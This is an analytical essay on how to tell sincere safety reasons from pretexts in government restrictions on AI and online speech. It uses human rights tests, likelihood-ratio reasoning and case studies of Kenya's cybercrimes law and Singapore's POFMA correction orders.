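# Telling genuine safety reasons from pretexts in government restrictions on AI systems

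## What makes a safety rationale a pretext

Governments restrict AI by barring chatbots from producing certain text or images, deciding who may use the most capable models, and refusing to deal with developers they distrust. They usually cite safety, which can include national security, public order, the protection of children and the integrity of elections. Often that is the real reason, but sometimes officials want to quiet their critics or make a company obey, and they cite safety because it sounds best. The public will put up with censorship if it believes every safety claim, and will go without rules it needs if it believes none.

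A *restriction*, here, is any government act that limits what an AI system may produce, who may have it, or which developer may sell it. The *safety rationale* is the harm the government says it wants to prevent. A *pretext* is a stated reason that differs from the government's real reason for adopting or applying the restriction. The real, unstated reason is the *ulterior purpose*. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 18* (2025), a page of case summaries, includes a clear example from outside AI, Sytnyk v. Ukraine. The government said it had prosecuted the applicant to prevent corruption in the public service, but the judges found that the predominant purpose was to attack his moral and professional integrity.

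Officials often have *mixed motives*, so a restriction may serve both a real safety aim and an ulterior purpose. Under the *predominant purpose test*, the court then decides according to the main purpose.

A pretext must also conceal the real aim. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI output to align with "socialist core values" and forbid it from inciting the overturn of the socialist system. These rules restrict speech severely, but when regulators openly announce a political aim, they are not using a pretext for it, even if the restriction is indefensible.

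The Chinese rules are *AI content rules*, which govern what a system may produce or require someone to label or remove its output. Other restrictions limit the release of a model or access to it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues for a licensing scheme like those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A developer would need approval to train a model, to publish its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or to offer it to customers over the internet. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration briefly restricted foreign access to one Anthropic model in June 2026. A government can also sanction the developer itself, as the same administration did in March 2026 when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. *From oversight to coercion*, a June 2026 essay for The Conversation by the philosopher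 Michael Gregory, starts from that case.

### Where a pretext can enter

In a hypothetical case, a country votes in nine months, and its electoral commission finds that chatbots sometimes give voters the wrong polling day. One popular chatbot, Finch, also gives accurate answers about a minister's road contracts.

The government may adopt the rule itself as a pretext. The minister doesn't care about polling days but wants Finch offline during the campaign, and so pushes through a requirement that every chatbot pass a long accuracy review before it answers voters' questions. The rule's wording is neutral and it applies to every chatbot, but the stated reason for adopting it is false.

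A pretext can also enter through a bill's wording. The commission drafts a bill in good faith, forbidding false statements about when, where and how to vote. In committee, an ally of the minister adds a ban on output that "undermines confidence in public institutions". The commission's rationale is still sincere and remains in the preamble, but it doesn't explain the added ban.

Suppose instead that the bill passes exactly as the commission wrote it, but the enforcement office fines Finch for giving the wrong polling day twice and ignores forty such errors by a rival that declines to discuss road contracts. This is *selective enforcement*, in which officials apply a general rule mainly to some people, such as the government's critics.

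The minister's motive shows up in the messages and minutes from before the vote, the added words in the successive drafts, and the lopsided fines in the enforcement record. Someone who reads only the finished statute might notice the added words but could not see the motive or the fines.

People often mistake other failings for pretext. If the commission had tested the chatbots badly and found errors that were not there, its rule would rest on an honest error. If it had forbidden chatbots to discuss elections at all, it would be guilty of overcaution, because it would be acting on a real fear but restricting too much. Irene Khan, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression until 2026, makes this kind of criticism in her final report. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’* summarises her warning that blanket age bans on social media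 may be disproportionate, discriminatory and ineffective. A ban could have all these faults even if the government's only motive was to protect children.

The hardest case to distinguish from a pretextual law is a sincere law that somebody later abuses. *Regulation or Repression?* (DiResta and Jackson, 2025) defends the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on large online platforms. It concedes, however, that the disinformation code attached to the Act never clearly defines "disinformation", and that the wrong government could exploit this. If one did, the officials who exploited the code would be the ones acting on a pretext. That would not prove that the original legislators lied, though critics could fairly complain that they drafted loosely.

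Ball and Hackemann point out that the methods used to stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold historical facts or political opinions, and that a government could cite national security to stretch the legal category of "harmful content" to cover them. So we can't infer a government's motive just from the existence of a filter or a law requiring one.

### The three-part test

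Human rights law has a standard for restrictions on expression, and motive is only a small part of it. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, set it out in its General Comment No. 34 of 2011. In plain words:

1. The limit must be in a law that people can find and understand, and the law must not leave officials unlimited discretion.
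2. It must serve an aim on a short list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, which among other things means choosing the least intrusive measure that would work.

The state must show precisely what the threat is and that it has a "direct and immediate connection" to the expression the state wants to limit. In October 2025 four international monitors of free expression applied this standard to AI in the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, adding that restrictions should not suppress legitimate political commentary or satire. They also said that an AI system cannot itself claim human rights, and that the rights at stake are those of people seeking, receiving and passing on information. A June 2026 declaration, also published by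 the OSCE (2026), applies the same test to restrictions on children's access to information online.

A restriction can fail this test without being a pretext. An overcautious rule, for example, fails on necessity even if everyone behind it was honest. A well-drafted pretext passes the first two parts, since any competent government can write a precise law and name an aim from the list. The committee addresses pretext directly in one requirement, that officials apply a restriction only for the purposes the law prescribes, but it gives no method for finding out what their purposes actually were.

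The test also fits some AI restrictions better than others. A content rule plainly affects expression, but it is an open question whether limits on release do. Mark and Scher, writing about the United States Constitution, expect its free-speech guarantee to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

### Two opposite worries

Gregory fears that "safety" is turning into a word for control. He argues that authoritarian governments often don't need to censor technology directly, because they can discredit the protections they dislike. He cites the "Preventing Woke AI" executive order of July 2025, which in his reading left companies free to handle their products as before but made basic ethical safeguards politically damaging to keep. He also argues that contracts and policy documents have shifted the meaning of AI safety away from protecting the public and toward making systems the state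 can control. In his view, this can happen without anyone at the companies lying, and their safety teams still do rigorous work, but it now serves the government's ends. He concludes that in authoritarian regimes safety regulation becomes a tool for coercing compliance.

That is a large conclusion to draw mostly from one administration. Much of the essay also concerns a government pressing companies to drop safeguards, which differs from restricting companies on a false claim of safety. Khan's evidence covers more governments. In June 2025, in ReliefWeb's *Reverse the decline of freedom of expression*, she reported that some states had "criminalised political expression under the guise of fighting disinformation". A year later, at OHCHR's press conference *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, she said liberal democracies were among the governments increasingly using criminal law against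 dissent.

Khan's 2025 statement also describes the reverse abuse, in which politicians incite hatred and then denounce the ban on incitement as censorship. DiResta and Jackson's article is mainly about this second worry, that a charge of pretext can be used to attack needed rules. American politicians and commentators had called the Digital Services Act a censorship law. DiResta and Jackson answer that it is mainly about transparency, and that it cannot require a platform to remove content unless the content is illegal under European law. They also point out that Meta helped to write the disinformation code and praised its results, then joined the complaints about European censorship while under investigation. They describe tech executives "looking to avoid obligations they once voluntarily embraced". This evidence about motive is only suggestive. A complaint may still be true when the company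 making it wants to escape a rule, and so may a safety claim from a government that wants to suppress speech.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, and Sacks claims that Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He repeated the claim in August 2026, according to Kahn. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that many of the rules it has backed exempt smaller firms or less capable models. Kahn agrees with Amodei that rules are needed, and notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Sacks's accusation is against a company rather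 than the government, and legislators may sincerely adopt a rule that a company promotes for selfish reasons. In that case the safety rationale is not a pretext on the government's part.

A forum post, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, names the countermove, in which an industry cries "capture" to escape regulation. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. The nearest evidence is in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of mechanisms by which companies and governments bend or weaken oversight of AI. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it. None of these is an accusation of pretext, so the study supports a general worry about industry influence better than the particular worry about false accusations. It also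 did not try to measure how far capture extends.

### Signs of pretext as diagnostic tests

Someone who shares Gregory's fears and someone who shares DiResta and Jackson's can agree about every visible feature of a law and still disagree about whether its safety rationale is a pretext.

Motives are hidden, so people judge them by signs: a vague key term, a missing study of the harm, fines that land only on critics. A sign of this kind works like a medical test, and it can go wrong in the same two ways. A *false alarm* is a sincere restriction judged pretextual. A *miss* is a pretextual restriction judged sincere. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much the sign is worth as evidence:

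likelihood ratio = (share of pretextual restrictions that show the sign) ÷ (share of sincere restrictions that show it)

A vague term is evidence of pretext only if it is more common in censorship laws than in honest ones, and it is easy to overlook how common it is in honest laws. Even if nearly every censorship law contains a vague term, the vagueness is almost no evidence of pretext if nearly every honest law contains one too, because the ratio of the two rates is then close to one.

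Suppose that a vague key term appears in 80% of pretextual restrictions and 20% of sincere ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. Two countries each adopt 1,000 restrictions, of which 5% are pretexts in one country and half are in the other. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | Pretexts rare | Pretexts common |
|---|---|---|
| Pretextual restrictions | 50 | 500 |
| Pretextual, with a vague term | 40 | 400 |
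| Sincere restrictions | 950 | 500 |
| Sincere, with a vague term | 190 | 100 |
| Chance that a vague restriction is a pretext | 40 of 230, or 17% | 400 of 500, or 80% |
| Chance that a precise restriction is a pretext | 10 of 770, or 1% | 100 of 500, or 20% |

Vague wording is equally good evidence of a pretext in both countries. But where pretexts are rare, most vague laws have genuine safety reasons behind them, and a critic who denounces them all will be wrong about five times in six. The same critic will be right four times in five where pretexts are common, and even a precisely worded law there deserves some suspicion.

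A quicker way to do this calculation is to multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 4, odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, which is the 17% in the table. A second sign of the same strength would raise them to 16 to 19, or 46%, but only if it is independent of the first. Vague terms and wide official discretion tend to occur together, so treating them as separate signs partly counts the same evidence twice. Signs can also become less reliable, because once drafters know that critics look for vague terms, the cunning ones will write precise laws and more pretexts will be missed.

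How confident someone should be that a restriction is a pretext before condemning it depends on which mistake does more harm. If striking down a sincere rule does three times the harm of leaving a pretext in place, it makes sense to condemn the restriction only when confidence is above 75%. If leaving the pretext in place does three times the harm, the threshold falls to 25%. Mark and Scher have reason to use the higher threshold because they think a government that waits for an AI catastrophe before acting may have waited too long, while a journalist facing prison under a "safety" law has reason to use the lower one.

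The weakest number here is the initial estimate of how many restrictions are pretexts. No country records its officials' true motives, so people tend to base this estimate on what they already think of the government. To settle an argument, a sign must be strong enough to persuade someone who started with the opposite view. If that person puts the odds of a pretext at 1 to 19, the sign needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to bring them past even odds. A sign that appears in 80% of pretexts would therefore have to appear in only about 4% of sincere restrictions.

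## Vague offences: Kenya's false-information law and the record of similar laws

Critics of Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 object above all to its vague wording and long prison terms. Neither feature proves much by itself, but there is more evidence to consider in Kenya because prosecutors have used the Act for years and judges have argued over it in public. Some of the cases involve AI. Prosecutors accused one student, for example, of posting an AI-generated picture of the president's coffin.

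### The offences and the reasons for them

Section 22 punishes anyone who intentionally publishes "false, misleading or fictitious data" and means others to take it as authentic. Kenya Law's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes* gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison, a fine of five million shillings (about $39,000), or both. Section 23 carries the same maximum fine but up to ten years in prison. It applies to anyone who knowingly publishes false information that is meant to cause or does cause "panic, chaos, or violence", or that is "likely to discredit the reputation of any person".

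Section 27, on cyber harassment, doesn't require a falsehood. The Committee to Protect Journalists' article *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026) reports that the section covers messages that are likely to make the recipient fear violence or lose property, that "detrimentally" affect the person, or that are indecent or "grossly offensive". The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of 20 million shillings, according to *Kenya*, a statement by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that took part in the litigation.

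The Act doesn't define "false information", "detrimentally affect" or "grossly offensive". The words "intentionally" and "knowingly" give people who make honest mistakes less protection than it might seem. On one reading, the only intent section 22 requires is that readers take the information as authentic, and someone who forwards a rumour they believe intends that too. In section 23, "knowingly" could mean that the person knew the information was false, or only that they knew they were publishing it. The wording "knowing it to be false" would have removed the ambiguity.

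The government could point to a real danger. *Kenya's Internet Intermediaries under Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act* (2018) reports a consensus after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 that text and online messages had stirred up ethnic hatred and rallied mobs to the violence that followed. Section 22 lists war propaganda, incitement to violence, hate speech and ethnic incitement, the categories that Kenya's constitution already excludes from free-speech protection. In court, the attorney general and the police chief relied on the state's duty of care to its citizens. After they lost on sections 22 and 23, the director of public prosecutions told the Supreme Court that the ruling had left a "legal vacuum" in the regulation of false publications and harmful conduct online.

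The challengers' lawyers had already argued on appeal that the National Cohesion and Integration Act of 2008 made hate speech a crime, and the judges remarked that the other side had hardly contested the point. If hate speech was already illegal, the 2018 sections mostly added punishment for falsehoods that cause panic or damage someone's reputation. A government could sincerely want to prevent panic, but the reputation clause is harder to explain as a safety measure. Kenyan judges had struck down a similar false-information offence in 2016 and criminal defamation in 2017, both after challenges by ARTICLE 19, and Parliament passed section 23 a year later.

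This is better evidence of an ulterior purpose than the vague wording, since a drafter worried about riots has no obvious need to bring back criminal defamation. It isn't conclusive, because legislators often re-enact a voided law honestly believing they have fixed it, and the first judge to review section 23 held that it differed from both earlier offences. As written, the section also protects a shopkeeper's reputation as much as a minister's.

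Critics also object to how the clauses got into the bill. The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies* records that the National Assembly added some clauses before passing the bill, mostly on content-related crimes, and that most of the Act fits the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime. Muthoni (2026), a Kenyan court reporter, writes in *Court invalidates law giving police a blank cheque to hunt online liars* that members of parliament "sneaked in" sections 22 and 23. Late additions deserve suspicion, but these are poor evidence of motive. The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE), which led the challenge, listed in its *Memorandum of Appeal* (2020) the sections that it said had unduly expanded the bill. They include section 23 and also section 37, which forbids sharing intimate images of others. If the list is right, members added a protection for victims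 of sexual humiliation along with a section that could be used to jail critics.

### Who was arrested

The figures on arrests and prosecutions are poor. NTV Kenya's *Court quashes sections of cybercrimes law used against bloggers, activists* reports that "dozens" of people, particularly young critics of the government, have faced arrest or prosecution since 2020, and that arrests rose after the anti-tax protests of June 2024. Most of the cases below come from CPJ. Lesilampa's case comes from BAKE (2026), and the date of Mokaya's acquittal comes from Dalanews' *Freedom for David Mokaya* (2026).

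| Person | Alleged act | Alleged offence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Mokaya, student | Posting an AI-generated image of President William Ruto's coffin | False information | Acquittal in February 2026 |
| Rose Njeri, software developer | Building a tool for emailing objections to the 2025 Finance Bill | Interference with a computer system | Four days' detention; the case ended in June 2025 without a conviction |
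| Albert Ojwang, blogger | Posting about corruption investigations involving a senior police officer | False publication | Death in police custody in June 2025 |
| Francis Lesilampa, Facebook user | Posting a satirical fake payment from a county governor | False information (section 23) | Acquittal in June 2026 |
| Collins Kweyu, journalist | Asking a judge to comment on allegations of corruption | Cyber harassment | A night's detention; police dropped the case and he became a state witness |
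| Peter Maseke Mwita, journalist | Sending a WhatsApp group a claim that a politician had links to a gang | Cyber harassment | Seven days' detention; not guilty plea in February 2026 |

Police said Ojwang had hit his head against a cell wall. A post-mortem found that somebody had probably beaten him to death.

The table alone cannot show selective enforcement. Everyone in it had annoyed or embarrassed somebody in power, but press-freedom groups and the bloggers' own association chose most of the cases, and they had no reason to collect prosecutions of ordinary swindlers. If the police have also charged hundreds of people for fake job offers and invented child abductions, the critics are a small part of the record. To show selective enforcement, someone would have to compare the critics with people who did the same thing on the government's behalf. CPJ describes a possible comparison group,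 the coordinated trolls who spread disinformation, abuse and threats against the protesters during the protests. Sections 23 and 27 appear to cover that conduct, but CPJ's article mentions no charges against any of the trolls. If police files confirmed that there were none, that would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than an undefined word in a statute. The prosecutors' office declined to discuss individual cases, but told CPJ that it weighs the evidence, the public interest and the need to prevent abuse of the legal process.

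Njeri's case is a problem for anyone who relies on vagueness to identify pretexts, because a government can also harass its critics with a law that most people would want. She had made it easier to email objections to a tax bill, and prosecutors charged her with an offence aimed at hacking rather than with publishing false information.

### The prosecution of Harrison Mumia

Harrison Mumia leads Kenya's atheist society and often speaks in public debates on religion and government. Gitonga (2026) reported in *Court frees Atheist Society president on bail over fake Ruto death posts* that detectives arrested him at home on 31 December 2025, after he criticised the president online. They took his phone and held him over the weekend. On 5 January he denied four counts under section 22 at Nairobi's Milimani law courts.

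Prosecutors alleged that he had used a Facebook account under the name Robinson Kipruto Ngetich to post a picture of Ruto lying on a bed, falsely portraying him as dead. They also accused him of posting similar pictures on his Instagram account, including one that showed the president critically ill. Nairobi Leo, a news site, described the pictures as AI-generated. Walter (2026), in *Atheists' leader Mumia charged over publishing false images of President Ruto*, called them "doctored", which could mean AI or ordinary photo editing. The charge doesn't depend on which method was used, because section 22 covers a false picture however it was made.

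Mumia's lawyer objected that the courts were still reviewing the Act. The state prosecutor replied that it remained in force, and that the offences were serious because they "target the office of the President" and involved misusing digital platforms to spread falsehoods. The magistrate released Mumia on cash bail of 500,000 shillings or a bond of one million.

A sincere prosecutor could have brought this case. Ruto was alive, so Mumia wasn't being punished for telling the truth, and a convincing picture of a dead president might well start a riot. Prosecutors also chose section 22, which has a two-year maximum, when section 23 would have allowed ten. But in court the prosecutor cited the dignity of an office rather than the risk of a riot, and section 22 didn't require him to show that anyone had panicked or was likely to. Because the law's safety rationale was preventing public disorder,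 his use of a different reason is some evidence that officials applied the law as a pretext, whatever Parliament intended in 2018.

The day after the Court of Appeal struck down section 22, Muthoni wrote that Mumia would be among those to benefit. Lesilampa's case shows how a defendant can benefit. A magistrate in Maralal acquitted him because his alleged offence no longer existed, and said that continuing the prosecution would do him "grave and irreparable injustice".

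### Two courts and one statute

BAKE went to court within two weeks of the president signing the Act and won a temporary suspension of 26 sections. On 20 February 2020, Justice James Makau of the High Court dismissed its petition and upheld the Act in full. In *The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE) v The Honourable Attorney General*, he started from the presumption that a statute is valid until a challenger proves otherwise. He held that the state must sometimes take active steps to protect people from one another, and that it has a legitimate interest in "the safety and integrity of information". He also said that because information travels so fast online, a court should judge a restriction by its effect on the public as well as on the person it silences.

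A judge who starts there is unlikely to catch a pretext. BAKE complained in its memorandum that Makau had made it prove that no less restrictive measure would work, although the constitution puts that burden on the state, and that he had justified sections 22 and 23 by national security, which neither section mentions. The memorandum is the losing side's account, but if the second complaint is accurate, it matters because a reason that a judge supplies two years later is not evidence of what legislators had in mind when they voted.

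Three judges of the Court of Appeal unanimously struck down sections 22 and 23 on 6 March 2026. They called the sections "akin to unguided missiles" that would hit people who had forwarded a message without knowing it was false. They held that terms such as "false", "misleading", "panic" and "chaos" were undefined, which gave officials too much freedom to decide what was criminal and put satire, opinion and reporters' mistakes at risk. Some of their reasoning was weaker. They said these offences might be hard to prove in a world without universal truths, but the same argument would apply equally to fraud. In Muthoni's account, they also said Galileo suffered for saying the earth was round. He suffered for saying that it moved, and the error could be either the judges' or the reporter's.

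In the quoted passages, the judges criticised the drafting but did not find a bad motive, which is compatible with a sincere Parliament having passed a badly drafted law. Their phrase "aimed at patrolling the social media space" comes closest to alleging a bad motive, but it appears in a complaint about how widely the sections reached. Elsewhere they left Parliament's purpose open, writing that if legislators had meant to criminalise the kinds of speech that the constitution excludes from protection, the sections "as drafted, have not succeeded in achieving that purpose". They also conceded that "some obnoxious characters would be better taken care of" under the law they were voiding.

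The winners described the ruling in stronger terms. ARTICLE 19 said the court had agreed that the government "weaponised" the sections against its critics, and BAKE made the same claim in June. But the summary BAKE published on the day of the judgment gives other grounds: the sections were too broad, they chilled speech, and other laws already dealt with the problem. In that summary, the judges warn about political misuse only when discussing the Act's search and surveillance powers, which they upheld because the police need a warrant to use them.

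The judges also upheld section 27. CPJ's *Kenya court strikes down 'fake news' sections of cyber law* (2026) reports that they found its provisions "clear" and held that the challengers had failed to show how it infringed free expression. Police had used this section against Kweyu and Mwita, and it still carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A government that wanted the Act mainly for use against journalists would therefore have lost less in March than the headlines suggested.

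Both sides went on to the Supreme Court. The director of public prosecutions filed a petition in April, and BAKE wrote in June that it was challenging other parts of the Act there. On 17 July, in *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya* (2026), five Supreme Court judges gave the Speaker seven days to file a late notice of appeal, without ruling on the merits. In September the police, the prosecutors and the national cybercrime committee issued a joint guide to what investigators must prove for each offence. Ngugi (2026) points out in *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA's Reach Against Journalists* that journalists can still face charges under other parts of the law.

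### The 2025 amendments

Parliament had meanwhile expanded the Act in October 2025. The amendments let the national cybercrime committee order internet providers to block websites and apps that it linked to terrorism, violent extremism, child sexual exploitation or other unlawful activities. They also made it a crime to send a communication "likely to cause" someone to commit suicide. CPJ notes that the amendments followed the protests of 2024, which young Kenyans had organised on social media. The timing may suggest that the amendments were aimed at such organising, but they came more than a year later, and the protests had also brought a wave of online threats that a legislator might honestly want to stop.

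On 2 July 2026 the High Court struck down both clauses. Blocking a website before a court has reviewed it is a *prior restraint*, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act* (Gichigi, 2026) reports that the judge called this "the most severe form of censorship" and objected that the clause lacked safeguards and set no threshold of evidence. The government's lawyers replied that court oversight was implied. The judge rejected this argument because Parliament had separately amended the Act to add another procedure that did involve the courts.

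That detail is better evidence of purpose than any undefined term. Legislators had just written a blocking procedure that required a judge, then wrote a second that didn't, and child protection doesn't explain why they needed the second. A committee can act within an hour, which matters because material showing child abuse does harm for every hour it stays up. But they could have had that speed by letting the committee block a site at once and requiring it to go before a judge the next day.

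The judge drew no conclusion about motive, and she rejected the claim that Parliament had rushed the amendments through without properly consulting the public. She also put the burden of proof on the state, whereas Makau had started by presuming the law valid. ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026) reports her finding that the suicide clause was vague and speculative because it punished communication "likely" to have a result. Yet the original section 27 also punishes messages "likely" to cause fear or loss, and four months earlier the Court of Appeal had called that section clear. Senior judges disagree about which parts of one statute are vague, so an outsider's judgment that a law is vague is unreliable evidence of bad faith.

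### Misinformation laws in eighty countries

Kenya is a single case, and it is well documented partly because its courts work. *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, 2025) draws on news reports, academic work and legislative proposals for 177 countries and territories. It found that 80 countries passed or amended laws against misinformation between 2010 and 2022. Only 16 countries did so in the first six years, compared with 75 from 2016 onward.

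They then sorted the laws' provisions into four kinds and counted them by type of government, using classifications from V-Dem, a project that rates the world's political systems. The table below merges the two kinds of autocracy, and likewise the two kinds of democracy. The percentages, calculated from their counts, show each kind of provision's share of its row.

| | Jail | Fines | Content control | Administrative rules | Total |
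|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 45 (33%) | 48 (35%) | 28 (20%) | 17 (12%) | 138 |
| Democracies | 21 (44%) | 18 (38%) | 4 (8%) | 5 (10%) | 48 |

Criminal penalties are normal in this kind of law whether autocracies or democracies write it, so we can infer very little from their presence in Kenya's Act about why Parliament passed it. Autocracies wrote nearly three quarters of the provisions, but prison terms make up a larger share of the democracies' provisions. If we used autocracy as a proxy for pretext, the threat of jail would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.75. That would make it slight evidence of sincerity, which nobody should believe.

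Content control, meaning orders to remove or correct material, such as the correction orders that Singapore's ministers issue, is a better indicator. It makes up about 2.4 times as large a share of provisions in autocracies as in democracies. That ratio would raise odds of 1 to 19 to about 1 to 8, but it is based on only four provisions in democracies.

Autocracy is also a bad stand-in for pretext, because an autocrat may honestly fear a false rumour about a vaccine and an elected government may want to jail a reporter. The comparison is partly circular. V-Dem considers freedom of expression when it classifies a country, so a government that imprisons its critics is more likely to count as an autocracy. The table also doesn't record how clearly each law defined its terms, and democracies draft vaguely too, as the European Union's disinformation code shows.

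Some governments don't appear in the count because their existing laws were already enough. Bradshaw and colleagues left out older laws that officials put to a new use. They give the example of Iran, where prosecutors have often jailed journalists over online "misinformation" under long-standing defamation laws.

The same authors also examined motives more directly by reviewing 57 articles and other texts on why countries passed these laws. They coded the explanations in each text, allowing more than one. The state's desire to control information came up in 25 texts, and revelations about harm done by online platforms in 26. Scholars therefore cite the ulterior purpose and the safety rationale about equally often, and some cite both. The counts cover only texts in English, mostly about particular countries or regions, and they reflect scholars' explanations without showing which one fits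 a given law.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that misinformation is too old to explain the sudden rise in such laws, and that political leaders had to build it up into a security threat. They don't deny that it does harm. Their argument counts against any government that claims to face an entirely new danger, but the timing also fits sincere motives, since legislators who learned after 2016 what was happening on the platforms would have started writing laws then too. In 2020, 17 countries passed misinformation laws specific to COVID-19, but we can't tell from that count which governments were frightened by the pandemic and which found it convenient.

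The most useful difference they report is who faces the penalty. In liberal democracies, including Canada and Australia, jail terms and fines fell on social media executives or on people who knowingly interfered in a democratic process for a foreign government. In autocracies they often fell on individuals and journalists for their posts. By that measure Kenya's sections 22 and 23 resemble the autocracies' laws, because they exposed anyone with a Facebook account to punishment and required no link to a foreign power or an election.

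## Who decides what is false: Singapore's ministerial correction orders

Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019, or POFMA, a minister makes the first decision on whether a statement is false, even when the statement criticises that minister. POFMA is more carefully drafted than the Kenyan statute, in which appeal judges struck down two offences partly because words such as "false" were undefined. Most POFMA orders also leave the disputed post online with a notice attached, so someone who looked only for vague offences and arrests would find little to report.

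### How an order works

According to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026), an order requires both that someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and that it is in the public interest to act.

The first condition is fairly tight, because a statement counts as one of fact only if a reasonable person would take it that way. The second is much looser, because an order is in the public interest if it is "necessary or expedient" for one of several purposes. The Singapore Judiciary's case brief *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* lists among these protecting elections from improper influence and preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. In the hypothetical chatbot bill, the minister's ally slipped in a clause much like the second of these. Singapore's Parliament adopted its own version openly, after the law minister warned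 of "a serious loss of trust in governments", so the purpose isn't hidden. But the clause does let a minister treat damage to the government's standing as a harm to the public.

The Act gives ministers several powers. The POFMA Office's totals cover the period to 1 July 2026 and include a few orders that the authorities later cancelled or lifted.

| Power | What it requires | Times used |
|---|---|---|
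| Correction direction | The person who made the statement adds a notice; the original stays up | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | A platform sends the notice to users who saw the statement | 39 |
| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers or broadcasters carry a notice to their whole audience | 5 |
| Stop communication direction | The person stops publishing the statement and may have to remove it | 0 |
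| Disabling direction | A platform blocks the statement in Singapore | 0 |
| Account restriction direction | A platform shuts out bots or fake accounts | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers block a site, for example after it ignores a direction | 5 |
| Access disabling order | A platform blocks a "declared online location" that breaks the rules for such sites | 3 |

A minister can make a site a *declared online location* if it has carried at least three different falsehoods that led to directions and were first posted within six months. The site must then warn its readers, and nobody may profit from running it.

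Ministers have thus never used the Act to order a speaker to take a post down. They have also never used its power to deal with bots and fake accounts, although manipulation is in the Act's title. Perhaps no such campaign called for it, and Singapore has since passed a separate law on election deepfakes. Ministers have mainly used the Act to answer people and outlets they can identify.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General and another appeal* (2021) shows how much faster an order takes effect than a recipient can overturn it. On 14 December 2019, the manpower minister gave the Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), an opposition party, until four o'clock the next afternoon to put notices on an article and two Facebook posts about job losses, and the party complied. An appeal goes first to the minister, so on 3 January 2020 the party asked the minister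 to cancel the orders, and the minister refused three days later. The party went to the High Court on 8 January and lost just four weeks later, on 5 February. But the Court of Appeal didn't rule until 8 October 2021, almost 22 months after the orders, and by then Singapore had held a general election.

### What the courts can and can't review

UKSLSS, a society of Singaporean law students in Britain, lists the grounds on which a court may set a direction aside: the recipient didn't communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement is true or isn't one of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The list doesn't include the public interest, which the Court of Appeal treated as a question for the minister alone.

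Appeals can fail to expose a pretext. A minister who wanted to wear down a critic would wait for the critic to say something false and ignore equally false statements by friends. The critic would appeal and rightly lose, because the statement was false, and the judges would have no occasion to ask why the minister had picked that statement.

The courts review falsity more seriously, and they have the final say on it. Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site, reported that Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon rejected as "untenable" the idea that a statement is false because a minister has identified it as false.

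Two High Court judges had disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. In the SDP's case, Justice Ang Cheng Hock put it on the minister, because free speech was the starting point and because there was a "clear information asymmetry" between a ministry and a speaker with far fewer resources. In a case brought by The Online Citizen, a news site critical of the government, Justice Belinda Ang put it on the speaker.

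The Court of Appeal agreed with her. The recipient must first show a *prima facie* case, meaning enough to raise a reasonable suspicion that the order is defective. The minister must then produce evidence in reply, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right. The judges reasoned that the law presumes officials act lawfully, and that without this rule a recipient with no evidence could force a minister to defend every order in court.

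The Online Citizen's case supports that worry. The site had repeated a Malaysian group's claim that Singapore's prison officers kicked a prisoner's neck to break it if the rope snapped during a hanging. After the ruling, the home affairs ministry pointed out that the site had not tried to prove the claim (MHA, 2021). Still, the burden is much heavier for someone whose claim depends on records that only the government holds. For example, a blogger who writes that a ministry buried a report can't easily produce the report.

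The court also decided that an order can stand if one reasonable reading of a post is false, even if another is true. The SDP had written of "a rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals, managers, executives and technicians losing their jobs. The Court of Appeal upheld the order because a good number of readers would take this to mean a rising *number*. Justice Ang had rejected that reading because it ignored the word "proportion", but had upheld the order on a different one. The SDP won on a graphic about "local" employment. The minister had counted permanent residents as local, but the Court of Appeal found that readers wouldn't have.

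The judges chose this rule because the Act exists to answer falsehoods quickly. The rule is sensible for a rumour about poisoned water, but in an argument about labour statistics it lets the minister choose the least charitable reading that a court will accept as reasonable.

### Who receives the orders

By July 2026 the POFMA Office had counted 92 cases, some of which produced several directions. Between January 2020 and March 2023 there were 38 cases, 21 of which (55%) concerned COVID-19. A government trying to stop false claims about a new disease would have produced much the same record, whether or not it also had other motives.

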